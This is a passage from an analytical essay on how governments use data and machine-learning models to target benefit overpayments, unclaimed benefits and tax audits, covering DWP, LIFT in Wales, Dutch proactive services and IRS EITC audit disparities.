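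A count of 100 fraud models is better evidence for the first premise than any single scandal, because it describes a whole programme of work. But it covers only one side of the comparison. Denmark may also use the same records to pay some people without requiring a claim, and the count wouldn't include those payments.

### What British models predict

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one machine-learning model in live use by October 2025 and four more in development or testing. The National Audit Office describes what each is for.

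| Subject of the model | What DWP wants it to find | Stage in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances | Requests for Universal Credit advances that are likely to be fraudulent | Live since May 2022 |
| Self-employment | Earnings that claimants haven't fully declared | In development since 2022-23 |
| Savings | Financial assets that claimants haven't fully declared | In development since 2022-23 |
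| Partners | Partners whom claimants haven't declared | In development since 2022-23 |
| Existing claims | Fraud and error in Universal Credit claims | In development |

DWP defined the first four in terms of a loss to the state. The fifth description does not specify who loses money, since an error can cost either the state or the claimant.

An advance is a loan that supports a new claimant until the first regular payment. DWP trained the live model on past claims, and it scores each request for fraud risk. If the score passes a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker decides. The caseworker sees flagged requests mixed with a control group and doesn't know which are which, a precaution against trusting the software too much. DWP found the model about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. It also found that the model flagged older people and foreign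 nationals more often than the later decisions justified.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and saved less than £5 million. DWP couldn't say whether this covered the cost of the model. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £4.4 million, only about 0.1% of the £4.5 billion that DWP saved through all its counter-fraud work in the same three years.

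Up to at least 2025, Britain's automated search for benefit overpayments has relied mostly on simple rules that select claims and on thousands of people who then check them, with little use of machine learning.

### Targeted Case Reviews

The largest of these efforts is Targeted Case Review, in which staff review Universal Credit claims already in payment. DWP started it in February 2022 with seven agents at one site. By early 2025 it had reached its target of 5,930 agents, including about 2,600 at an outside contractor.

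Software chooses most of the claims, using rules that flag behaviour or circumstances suggesting a higher risk of error. DWP also picks some at random, to catch new kinds of mistake. An agent gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence, then interviews them by phone. DWP can suspend payments to claimants who miss the deadline. The agent may correct the claim, or refer it to the counter-fraud team if they suspect fraud.

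In May 2025 DWP announced that the programme had blocked £1 billion of incorrect payments, and said that it also ensures that underpaid people receive the money they are entitled to. The published results don't show how often reviews lead to this second outcome. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) covers 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. Staff found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21 per cent, a total that combines underpaid and overpaid claims. The other 906,340 claims were correct. Many of those were false positives, but not all, because DWP had chosen some of the claims at random.

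The savings figure is easier to interpret because it counts only overpayments, both past and prevented. Suppose a claimant was overpaid £100 a month for ten months, and DWP assumes the error would have lasted another twelve. The review then saves £2,200, made up of £1,000 already overpaid and £1,200 prevented. A claimant underpaid by £100 a month for the same ten months adds one to the number of incorrect claims but nothing to the savings.

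DWP reports two totals for the savings up to March 2025, £1,168 million and £581 million, both from the same reviews. The larger total counts future savings in the month when staff find the error, while the smaller counts each saving only when DWP would have made the payment. The programme cost about £358 million over those three years, so on DWP's own assumptions it saved more than it cost, which is an ordinary reason for a government to expand it.

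The savings targets have grown quickly. DWP first expected to save £2 billion by 2026-27. When Stevens explained the scheme to welfare rights advisers in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the target was £6.4 billion by 2027-28, from around 8 million reviews. DWP later raised it to £13.6 billion by March 2030. DWP's counter-fraud work as a whole saved £1.35 billion in 2023-24, against a target of £1.3 billion, and £2.0 billion in 2024-25, against a target of £1.7 billion. The measures the National Audit Office describes include no matching target for money that reviewers restore to claimants.

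A review that looks equally hard for overpayments and underpayments can still affect the two groups of claimants unequally. Stevens quotes DWP as saying that it will correct claims "retrospectively" and recover overpayments, though he warns that a blanket policy of doing this could be unlawful. Claimants who failed to report a change that would have raised their award normally get the higher amount only from the date of the new decision. If each error was £100 a month for two years, the overpaid claimant may owe £2,400, while the underpaid claimant may get only an extra £100 the next month. This difference comes from benefit law, so it isn't evidence of what the reviews' designers wanted.

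The rules for choosing claims also seem to take too little account of earlier reviews. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews of the same person. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts for whom this safeguard failed twice, although her doctor had already warned the department. DWP reviewed her again less than three months after one review ended, and again in November 2026, less than six months after another. It apologised and told her that she would face no further reviews. One case can't show how often the safeguard fails.

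The programme is now expanding to pensioners. *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (PublicTechnology, 2025) reported that the government had extended Targeted Case Review by a year to 2031 and announced reviews of Pension Credit claims, to run from 2026 until 2029. Existing Pension Credit claimants often miss an extra amount for severe disability, so reviewers will have a good chance of finding underpayments. DWP could easily publish how many underpayments and overpayments they correct.

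### Two statements about machine learning

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the results were for different groups. The minister gave no numbers and replied that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to pick out claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. This may look like a contradiction, but the two statements are about different steps:

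1. The model selects a claim for review.
2. An agent reviews the claim.
3. If the agent suspects fraud, they refer it to the counter-fraud team.
4. The counter-fraud team investigates.

DWP says claim reviews "are not fraud investigations", though they can lead to one. By that definition, the model under test sends a claim to step 2, and only a person can send it on to step 4. The minister's statement would be false if a model's output went straight to the counter-fraud team, but it stays true however many investigations begin with a claim that a model selected, because a person decides whether to send each one on. It would also be true if DWP had already been running the test when the minister replied.

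The reply is also consistent with the advances model, which sends risky requests to a caseworker who decides whether to pay. This isn't a fraud investigation either. The reply was accurate but unhelpful. The MP wanted to know what the models lead to and whom they affect, and DWP could have cited the roughly 7,000 rejected advances it had already disclosed to Parliament.

The direction of automation depends more on which outcome DWP trained the new model to predict. Past reviews would supply at least two candidates. If analysts used every claim that staff found incorrect, the model could rank underpaid claimants highly as well as overpaid ones. If they used the amount saved, underpaid claims would count as zero, just like correct ones, and the model would learn to rank both low. DWP has reason to choose the second, because its existing reviews target higher-value errors and it measures success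 mainly by savings. The choice matters even if staff make every decision, because they can only correct the claims that reach them.

### Bank data under the 2025 Act

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law on 2 December 2025. It lets DWP require banks and other financial institutions to supply information to help it check claimants' eligibility. The minister responsible, Western (2026), told Parliament that the whole Act should bring in £2.1 billion by 2030-31. He said the bank data would help find "potential overpayments earlier" and keep claimants out of debt.

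Bank data could in principle reveal underpayments too. Universal Credit normally stops when a claimant has more than £16,000 in savings. Between £6,000 and £16,000, DWP deducts £4.35 a month for every £250, or part of £250, above £6,000. A claimant who has declared £10,000 therefore loses £69.60 a month. If their savings fall to £6,000 and they forget to tell DWP, they go on losing that amount. To find this claimant, DWP would have to ask for balances that had fallen below the declared amount, because a search for balances above £16,000 would miss them.

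It is unclear from officials' descriptions whether the Act allows that. The National Audit Office says the purpose is to help DWP verify "eligibility and entitlement", which is broad enough to include people entitled to more. Western mentions only overpayments. The answer depends on how the Act limits the purpose of a request to a bank, and a minister's summary can't change those limits.

DWP now classes this claimant's missing £69.60 a month as "unfulfilled eligibility" rather than an underpayment. So even if the Act's power covers every kind of incorrect payment, it might not cover this claimant.

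## Automated search for unclaimed benefits

In 2012, three years before Robodebt began, Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency at the time, was already comparing what people told it with tax records to find overpayments. Baker's *Match making*, a paper published that year for a think tank called the Australia Institute, proposed also using matching to find people who qualified for a payment but weren't getting it. If Baker is right that this was feasible, the critics' second premise holds for welfare. Their third premise, that such a search would serve the declared objective at least as well, depends on how many people it finds and how many of them end up with the money.

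Baker's test case was Parenting Payment, a benefit for parents on low incomes. An estimated 113,176 families appeared to qualify for it in 2008-09 but missed out, one for every four families that received it. They lost an average of A$206.63 a week. That comes to A$1,216 million a year if every family qualified for all 52 weeks, which is unlikely.

Centrelink found an overpayment in 9 per cent of the cases it reviewed in 2009-10, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of reviewed cases led to a fraud conviction. The overpayment rate is similar to the proportion of parents reporting no Parenting Payment who, Baker found, seemed to qualify for it. The similarity doesn't mean much, because the first is a share of reviewed claims and the second is a share of parents outside the benefit. A journal version, *Match Making* (2012), compares numbers of people instead. It estimates that the number of people missing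 out may be at least half the number overpaid, and that they miss appreciably more money than the government saves by recovering overpayments.

Neither version tested matching on government records. The estimates come from HILDA, a survey of Australian households, and some parents who reported receiving nothing may have forgotten a payment. An agency also can't use the survey to get a list of people to write to. Baker made a good case that there were enough people to justify looking for them, but only a search of real records could show whether matching would find them.

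### How a low-income tracker works

Some British councils now run such a search with the Low Income Family Tracker (LIFT). Its maker is Policy in Practice, the company behind the £24.1 billion estimate of unclaimed support. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The council gets permission to reuse the data, first from its own legal and IT staff and then from DWP or HMRC.
2. It sends Policy in Practice its files on people who get Housing Benefit, Council Tax Reduction or Universal Credit, and keeps them up to date.
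3. The software applies the rules of other benefits to each household's recorded circumstances, and lists households that seem to qualify for something they don't receive.
4. Staff choose a benefit to concentrate on and check the list for mistakes.
5. The council writes to the households, and sometimes follows up with a text, a call or a visit.
6. The resident makes a claim, and DWP or whichever body runs the benefit decides it.

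This resembles the search for C in the four-person file, but LIFT would never find C because it starts from benefit records, and C appears only on the payroll. LIFT can find only people who already claim one benefit and are missing another.

Applying the rules is difficult because similar benefits count the same things differently. DWP ran into this problem in 2023 when it searched Housing Benefit records for pensioners missing out on Pension Credit. *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version of the search reused the weekly income that those records attributed to people's savings. The Housing Benefit figure added £1 for every £250 of savings above £6,000, while Pension Credit adds £1 for every £500 above £10,000.

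Suppose Pension Credit tops people up to £200 a week, and a pensioner has an income of £180 and savings of £14,000.

```
Housing Benefit figure:  180 + (14,000 -  6,000) / 250 = 212   above 200, so not listed
Pension Credit rule:     180 + (14,000 - 10,000) / 500 = 188   should get 12 a week
```

The search would miss this pensioner even though every number in the file was correct.

### The Welsh pilot

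The Welsh Government paid for 12 local authorities to use LIFT between January 2025 and March 2026, and commissioned the consultancy Alma Economics to examine the results. The government's *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026) draws on interviews with councils that struggled as well as those that did well, which makes it more useful than a report on successes alone.

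Most councils began with Pension Credit. They typically contacted between 100 and 250 households in each campaign, and about 15 per cent of those households ended up with an award. The review puts this at around 20 awards per campaign. A Pension Credit award was worth £3,800 a year on average, and an award of Attendance Allowance, for older people who need care, about £4,500. Across all benefits, the campaigns added roughly £200,000 a year to residents' incomes in each authority. (That average leaves out authorities that never got as far as a campaign or had no figures to report.)

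These are the councils' own estimates. Some councils credited a campaign with awards that arrived at about the right time, while others telephoned people or relied on reports from Citizens Advice, a charity that helped many residents claim. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 15 per cent would have claimed anyway.

The reviewers also compared weekly Pension Credit claims and awards in Welsh authorities inside and outside the pilot, up to mid-November 2025. They found no clear difference in the trends. This is good evidence that LIFT had no large effect by then, but the comparison could have missed a small one. A typical authority makes about 400 new Pension Credit awards a year, so a campaign that produces 20 more raises the annual total by 5 per cent. Awards also came three to four months after the first contact, and most campaigns started in the second half of the pilot,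 so some results arrived too late to count.

Before any letters went out, councils took almost five months on average to set the system up, mostly because of approvals for sharing data, and none could use it before April 2025. The first lists were also much shorter than expected. Early figures from Policy in Practice had suggested that more than 2,000 pensioners in one area were missing out on Pension Credit, but the first dataset contained 150 to 180 possible cases. Another council expected to find thousands of people missing out on Universal Credit and found just over 100. Part of the gap may come from people who claim no benefits at all, because LIFT can't include them but an estimate for a whole area can.

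One council found that a significant proportion of the people on the lists already received the benefit or didn't qualify for it. Its team of two had to check the names against other records, so the software added to their work, and they didn't launch a LIFT campaign until January 2026.

Some residents who did qualify took the council's letters for scams, and others feared that the council would force them into work or that they would lose the benefits they had. One council used white envelopes because people associate brown ones with debt. If that association is common, years of chasing debts may have made it harder for public bodies to get benefits to people.

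Staffing was the most persistent problem. Most councils had nobody working full time on LIFT and its campaigns, although personal contact seemed to work best. In one authority, a full-time member of staff visited 100 households, and 24 of them claimed new benefits. DWP gave Targeted Case Review 5,930 agents, though that is a national programme with a far larger caseload. Nobody has yet put comparable effort into a search for unclaimed benefits in Wales, so the modest results there are weak evidence of what a well-staffed search could achieve.

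Of the nine authorities the reviewers classified, four had made LIFT part of their routine work, three found it useful but lacked staff, and two had barely started using it effectively. The review doesn't fully compare costs and benefits, so it doesn't show whether the councils could have done better by spending the licence fee on more visits.

### The vendor's success figures

Policy in Practice's own account of its work is much more optimistic. The headline figure in its *How South Cambridgeshire District Council used data to secure over £4 million* (2026) is a projection of what residents will receive over the lifetime of their claims, based on how long claims usually last. The confirmed gain in the first year was a little over £500,000, about an eighth of the projected total.

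The company also reports more than 1,000 successful claims. Of these, 587 were payments from the Household Support Fund, which councils use to help people with essentials, and 69 were for a cheaper water tariff. Only 113 households gained Pension Credit. At the Welsh average of £3,800 a year, those awards would be worth about £430,000, so a small share of the claims may account for most of the money.

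South Cambridgeshire's half a million pounds is still a good result for one rural district, and well above the Welsh average of £200,000. But the district had a full year of use, while the Welsh councils lost months to setting up. Companies also tend to publicise the customers for whom their products worked, and the Welsh average leaves out councils that had no gains to report.

Policy in Practice also ran a campaign in London, with money from the Mayor, in which around 28 per cent made successful Pension Credit claims, nearly twice the Welsh rate. Yates and colleagues cite this figure, which DWP (2024) corrected about two weeks after first publishing their report. Such success rates depend heavily on who is counted, as DWP's own trial shows.

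### Writing to people who may qualify

A council using LIFT can tell people that they might qualify for a national benefit, but it can't award the benefit. The government department that runs the benefit can write to people, fill in part of the claim from its own records, or pay them without waiting for a claim.

DWP searched Housing Benefit records and found about 144,500 pensioner households across Great Britain that seemed to qualify for Pension Credit but weren't receiving it. As a test, it wrote to all 2,409 of those in ten council areas in July 2023, sent a reminder in September, and counted claims for almost four months.

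Early results then showed that 1,701 of the 2,409 households, about seven in ten, weren't eligible when DWP wrote to them. The search had missed some people's State Pension, their partner's State Pension, occupational pensions and income from certain other benefits. It had also selected people whose partner was already receiving Pension Credit. DWP corrected the criteria and recalculated the results for the 708 households that still met them.

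| Households | Sent a letter | Made a claim | Got an award | Got an award in areas without letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that DWP wrote to | 2,409 | 29.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Those that passed the corrected criteria | 708 | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.6% |

Yates and colleagues treat the 27.5 per cent as the better measure of success, and the Welsh reviewers quote it as the result of the trial. It is a fair measure of how well a letter works on someone who qualifies, but 11.1 per cent is the right figure for judging the search as DWP ran it, because it includes the other letters DWP sent. DWP had also used early results from the same exercise to help improve the criteria, so the higher rate needs confirming on new households.

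The ten areas weren't a random sample either, but a rate nearly five times that of the other areas is hard to explain without the letters. DWP estimates that the letters led to 211 awards that people wouldn't otherwise have claimed, worth about £510,000 a year. Its fraud model for advances has saved about £1.5 million a year across the whole country. Two mailings in ten council areas therefore led to awards worth about a third as much, and the money went to people who were missing out. This is good support for the third premise if the declared objective is to pay people the right amount.

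The letters had the largest effect on people due small amounts. Those due less than £10 a week were 14 times more likely to get an award if DWP had written to them, compared with about three times for those due £100 or more. People with a lot to gain are more likely to claim without a prompt.

Bad targeting also led some people to make unsuccessful claims. Of the 713 households that claimed, 446 had no award when DWP counted, although some of those claims were still being processed. In interviews, several people were frustrated that DWP had invited them to apply and then turned them down. Others whose claims failed were still glad that DWP was trying.

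Letters based on Housing Benefit records can reach only about one in six of the pensioners missing out on Pension Credit. DWP projected that wider use of the letters could lead to 32,000 to 41,000 more awards, raising take-up by one or two percentage points. DWP assumed that roughly 115,000 households were eligible, but only about 46,000 of the original 144,500 passed the corrected criteria. The rest of the 115,000 are presumably households that the first search missed, such as pensioners with savings like those in the example above.

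DWP says that in 2023 it first used Housing Benefit data to identify and contact these pensioners as part of its operations, but it had similar tools much earlier. For *Pension Credit eligible non-recipients*, Radford, Taylor and Wilkie drew a sample of 2,224 likely non-claimants from a database that already combined records from DWP, councils and HMRC. DWP had used joined records of this kind in 2010 to pay people as well as write to them.

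### Paying Pension Credit without a claim

Between November 2010 and March 2011, DWP paid a random sample of pensioners the Pension Credit it thought they were due but hadn't claimed. The money went straight into their bank accounts for 12 weeks. DWP wrote to them at the beginning and towards the end to explain how to claim if they wanted the payments to continue.

*Quantitative Evaluation of the Pension Credit Payment Study* (Radford, 2012) compares this group with another random sample, whose members DWP offered a home visit. The visiting officers helped people complete a claim form. This is a more demanding, human version of pre-filling, because software can copy a pension or an address into a form but can't ask the claimant for missing details. About 1.2 million other pensioners on DWP's list got no special help.

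| Group | Size | Successful claims by August 2011 | Reported cost per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for 12 weeks | 2,000 | 8.6% | £3,800 |
| Offered a visit | 2,000 | 13.1% | £600 |
| No special help | About 1.2 million | 2.9% | None |

The comparison of costs between visits and automatic payment is misleading because the two figures cover different things. Visits appear far better, even though only about 1,080 of the 2,000 people received one. But the £3,800 for automatic payment is the Pension Credit that DWP paid out during the 12 weeks, divided by the number of people who later claimed successfully. If DWP's estimates were right, this was money that the programme exists to pay. The £600 for visits covers officers' time and administration, and leaves out the benefit that the visited pensioners went on to receive.

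The 8.6 per cent is also an odd measure of automatic payment, because it measures what happened after DWP went back to requiring a claim. While the payments were automatic, 1,838 people received the money and only 17 opted out. Five months after the payments stopped, more than nine in ten of the sample had no successful claim. This suggests that having to claim was a large part of the problem, at least for those who really qualified.

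It is uncertain how many of them qualified. Radford didn't check the estimates for the people in the study, and reports that earlier analysis had found DWP's data too limited to pay Pension Credit accurately without a claim. However, most applicants who finished the process were entitled to something, since about 12.7 per cent of the paid group later applied and no more than 1.8 per cent had an application that failed or was still in progress. But people who suspected that they didn't qualify may not have applied.

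Participants gave various reasons for not claiming. In DWP's *Early findings from the evaluation of the Pension Credit Payment Study* (2011), some still thought they weren't entitled or didn't need the money, and others had health problems or forgot. Some hadn't realised that DWP had worked out an amount for them personally, and others worried that they might have to pay the money back. Radford, Holland and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Pension Credit payment study*, found that people were generally happy for the government to use their data in this way, so privacy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

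The missing data are a more serious obstacle to paying people permanently. Pension Credit depends on savings, caring responsibilities, disabilities and housing costs as well as income, and payroll records cover few of these. Morgan (2023), in *Automating Benefits*, shows that even data from another means-tested benefit may not fit Pension Credit's rules. For example, the value of a home where an older relative lives can be excluded under both Pension Credit and Council Tax Reduction, but the two define "relative" differently. A council's file might record only that the council excluded the home, not who lived there.

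Morgan, whose company makes benefit calculators and tools for finding claimants, concludes that existing data are good for choosing whom to approach but not for making awards. He thinks filling in part of a claim automatically is more practical, but someone still has to complete it, which removes much of the appeal of automation. He prefers to use data to find people and then send someone they trust to help them claim. The visits in DWP's trial and the doorstep calls in Wales both support this approach. But it is labour-intensive, and DWP had to take its visiting officers away from vulnerable people who normally relied on them.

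### Automatic payment and proactive services abroad

Some countries pay benefits without a claim. The OECD's *Modernising Access to Social Protection* reports that governments use linked records to enrol people automatically in a handful of programmes, including child benefits. Other governments use the records to fill in parts of a form or to tell people that they may qualify. Belgium, Chile, Estonia and France are among the few that increasingly link records to work out whether a particular person is eligible.

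Child benefits are a good place to start automated searches, because in many countries they depend mainly on a birth and an address, which the state already records. A means-tested benefit requires much more information. In the Netherlands, almost everyone entitled to the basic state pension, which has no means test, receives it, but official estimates suggest that 35 per cent of those eligible for general assistance, the country's minimum income benefit, do not. Linking records alone doesn't solve this problem. In Belgium, between 37 and 51 per cent of working-age people who qualify for social assistance still don't receive it, according to the OECD.

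The same report describes AI as rare in social protection. Governments use it mostly for chatbots and office work, and a few use it to help detect fraud. Finding people who are missing out on benefits relies on simpler techniques, so a lack of advanced technology doesn't explain why governments neglect it.

The Netherlands has gone further than most countries towards writing the search for non-claimants into law. On 29 September 2026 the lower house of parliament passed a bill on proactive services. Enneking (2026), in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening*, reports that municipalities will be able to use personal data and exchange information with the tax authority to point residents towards support they may be entitled to. The bill gives similar powers to two national benefit agencies. It allows all these bodies to notify people, but not to pay them automatically. A Dutch bill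 also needs the Senate's approval to become law.

Raad van State (2025), the council that advises on Dutch legislation, explains that the agencies could use their own records under the bill, but would need a government decree to use each other's or those of outside bodies. The agencies would have no duty to contact anyone. The government forecast that the data exchange would lead only 2.5 per cent of those missing out on general assistance to claim it. 1848.nl's *Dekking proactieve dienstverlening (algemene bijstand)* (2026) records that in September the minister found one-off money to include that benefit in 2027.

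The draft decree would also remove the legal basis for SyRI, a system that linked records to detect fraud and that the court in The Hague ruled against, according to 1848.nl's *Reactie op verzoek commissie over toezenden conceptbesluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW (Kamerstuk 36799)* (2026). The same decree would set the terms for using linked records to find people with unclaimed benefits.

Edgar Mulder, a member of parliament for the right-wing PVV, proposed an amendment that would let agencies enforce benefit rules using data supplied for proactive services, within their existing powers and privacy law. The minister advised against it in a letter, arguing that helping people and enforcing rules are different purposes (1848.nl, *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37*, 2026). Under Mulder's proposal, a municipality could have obtained someone's tax details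 to offer them a benefit, and then used the same details to investigate them. That possibility makes Maki's pessimism about welfare surveillance look more reasonable.

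## What tax audit software is told to look for

DWP had to write a new search to find pensioners who were missing out on Pension Credit, but a tax agency can sometimes change whom it pursues just by changing the quantity its software ranks people by. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have tested the effect of changing that quantity while keeping the records and the statistical method the same.

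The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, also runs the country's largest cash benefit for people on low incomes, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Workers claim it on their tax returns. It is refundable, meaning the IRS pays them the difference if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

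EITC claimants can get their returns wrong in two main ways. They can claim too much credit, for instance for a child who mostly lived with somebody else, or they can leave out income and pay too little tax. Many do both, because leaving out income can also make someone look poor enough for the credit.

### Two claimants, two rankings

Suppose the IRS can audit only one more tax return and has to choose between two claimants.

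| Claimant | Credit overclaimed | Other tax underreported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who claimed for a child who didn't qualify | $5,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
| A builder who hid most of the year's income | $3,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 |

The IRS will audit a parent who overclaimed a tax credit if its software ranks returns by overclaimed credit, but a builder who hid income if the software ranks them by total underreported tax. The maximum credit limits how much the parent can overclaim, while nothing similar limits how much income the builder can hide.

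Both rankings find money that citizens owe the state, so the direction of automation is the same. But their specified objectives differ, and the objective determines which citizens the IRS audits.

The IRS mostly uses the first kind of ranking for EITC claimants, and does so openly. In 2014 a program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. According to government documents, its purpose is to identify people who don't meet the rules for refundable credits. No examiner reviews the program's selections first.

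### Estimating audit rates by race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each person's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood.

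The researchers then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 taxpayers. Everyone in the first group has an 80 per cent chance of being Black, and everyone in the second has a 20 per cent chance. The IRS audits 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second.

```
Method 1: count each person as partly Black and partly not
   Black rate      = (0.8 x 20 + 0.2 x 8) / 1,000 = 1.76%
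   non-Black rate  = (0.2 x 20 + 0.8 x 8) / 1,000 = 1.04%
   gap             = 0.72 percentage points

Method 2: draw a line through the two groups and extend it
   gap             = (2.0% - 0.8%) / (0.8 - 0.2)  = 2.0 percentage points
```

Method 1 assumes that race makes no difference to audit risk within a group, so its estimate is too low if the IRS audits the Black members of a group more than the others. Method 2 assumes that race accounts for the whole difference between the groups, so its estimate is too high if the first group is also poorer and the IRS audits poorer people of every race more often. If both are true, the real gap lies between the two estimates.

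To find out whether they were true, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where many voters state their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. (For people who didn't claim the EITC, the upper limit is less secure.)

By the first method's estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. The second method gives a wider gap, and together the two imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

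The IRS may audit Black taxpayers more because they are more likely to claim the EITC, and it audits EITC claimants more than most people. This explains only part of the gap, because the IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. In the main calculation by Elzayn and colleagues, this difference among claimants accounts for 70 to 73 per cent of the overall gap, though other methods of dividing the gap give figures from 32 to 83 per cent.

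The racial gap in audit rates also depends on how often the IRS audits EITC claimants overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023) describes preliminary work by Hertz and colleagues, who found that auditing claimants and non-claimants at equal rates would narrow the gap as much as auditing Black and non-Black claimants at equal rates.

The gap among claimants almost certainly doesn't come from examiners treating people differently by race, because software chooses most of the returns to audit and race isn't one of its inputs. Differences in underreporting don't explain the gap either. Elzayn and colleagues found that among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

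### Four simulated ways to choose

Ordinary audits can't show what a different ranking would have found, because they don't reveal errors in the returns that the IRS didn't select. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year for research, and examiners check these returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They treated the EITC claimants in this sample as the whole population, ranked them in four ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent of each ranking, which matched the IRS's real audit rate for claimants.

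Two of the rankings used the true amounts that the research audits had found, which no agency could do without auditing everyone first. The other two used predictions from a random forest, the same technique as in the white-collar crime map. These predictions were based on largely the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns.

| Ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting found | Returns that underreported business income |
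|---|---|---|---|---|
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
| The IRS's real selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | | |

*(Audit rates by race use the first method.)*

Switching the prediction from overclaimed credits to total underreporting reverses the racial gap in audit rates and uncovers about 71 per cent more underreported tax per audit. The IRS keeps its methods confidential, but ranking by predicted overclaims produces almost the same audit rates as the IRS did, which is good evidence that this objective contributes to the real gap.

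The reversal happens because Black claimants more often make a mistake that leads to large credit overclaims. About 27 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants, had claimed for a child or other dependant who didn't qualify. A ranking by overclaims puts people who make this mistake near the top. Elzayn and colleagues don't try to establish why the rates differ, but they point to the rules on unmarried couples, who are more common among Black Americans. Someone who lives with a partner and helps support the partner's child may still not be allowed to claim for that child.

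The taxpayers who hide the most business income are disproportionately non-Black. They often earn too much to qualify for the EITC but report so little that they seem eligible. A ranking by overclaimed credits counts the credit they shouldn't have received but leaves out the rest of the tax they owe.

The objective explains only part of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. If the IRS had ranked claimants perfectly by credit overclaims, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points, but it was nearly 2. Errors in prediction probably account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a return, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's details. Better data could therefore narrow the gap even if the objective stayed the same.

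### The case for auditing credits

The IRS has a reasonable case for concentrating on credits. In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, IRS officials said that audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them. They also said that the credit's high rate of improper payments (around 25 per cent) calls for more enforcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that, between 2006 and 2008, the IRS estimated that 42 to 49 per cent of the returns that claimed the credit did so incorrectly.

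The IRS conducts almost all EITC audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit is over, which is much easier than recovering the money later. The Congressional Research Service also cites a GAO estimate that an hour of auditing brings in about as much from EITC claimants as from people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million.

Cost figures from Elzayn and colleagues strengthen this case. Audits of EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 each, compared with $23.09 for other EITC audits. Changing the objective to total underreporting would raise the share of audits with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent.

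```
                       average cost per audit                 found per audit   found per $1
credit overclaims      0.97 x 23.09 + 0.03 x 369.70 = $33        $5,952            $178
total underreporting   0.07 x 23.09 + 0.93 x 369.70 = $345       $10,164           $29
```

Spending an extra $312 per audit would therefore uncover an extra $4,212 in underreported tax. That is well worth it if Congress provides the extra money, but on a fixed budget the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits and, on these averages, would find less tax overall. This calculation is crude, because an agency doing fewer audits would keep those at the top of its list, which find more than the average. Elzayn and colleagues argue that narrowing the racial gap needn't conflict with efficient enforcement, and report that their main pattern largely holds after accounting for the higher costs. They accept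 that in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants.

Postal audits are cheap partly because some people never answer. If the IRS doesn't get a reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the credit, which takes an examiner very little time. Someone who moved and never saw the letter can lose a credit they were entitled to.

The IRS's main measure of audit success is the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that end without any change to the return, which it tries to keep low. GAO found that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer doesn't reply or sends too little evidence. Auditing someone whose return was correct therefore improves the rate if that person doesn't reply. The IRS also uses past results to plan future audits, so it may select more of the kinds of people who don't reply. Its own research found that Black taxpayers are less likely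 to reply than others.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two further objections to the cost argument. People audited over the EITC appear less likely to claim it in later years, even when the audit found they had done nothing wrong. Some research also finds that audits of high-income people bring in more per dollar spent, despite their higher initial cost.

The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. The IRS must still send the White House budget office a yearly plan for reducing improper payments, which has included EITC audits. But according to Elzayn and colleagues, federal law doesn't require the agency to put credit overclaims ahead of other underreported tax. The IRS therefore has considerable freedom to decide how much effort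 to put into finding them.

### Fewer credit audits and two pilots

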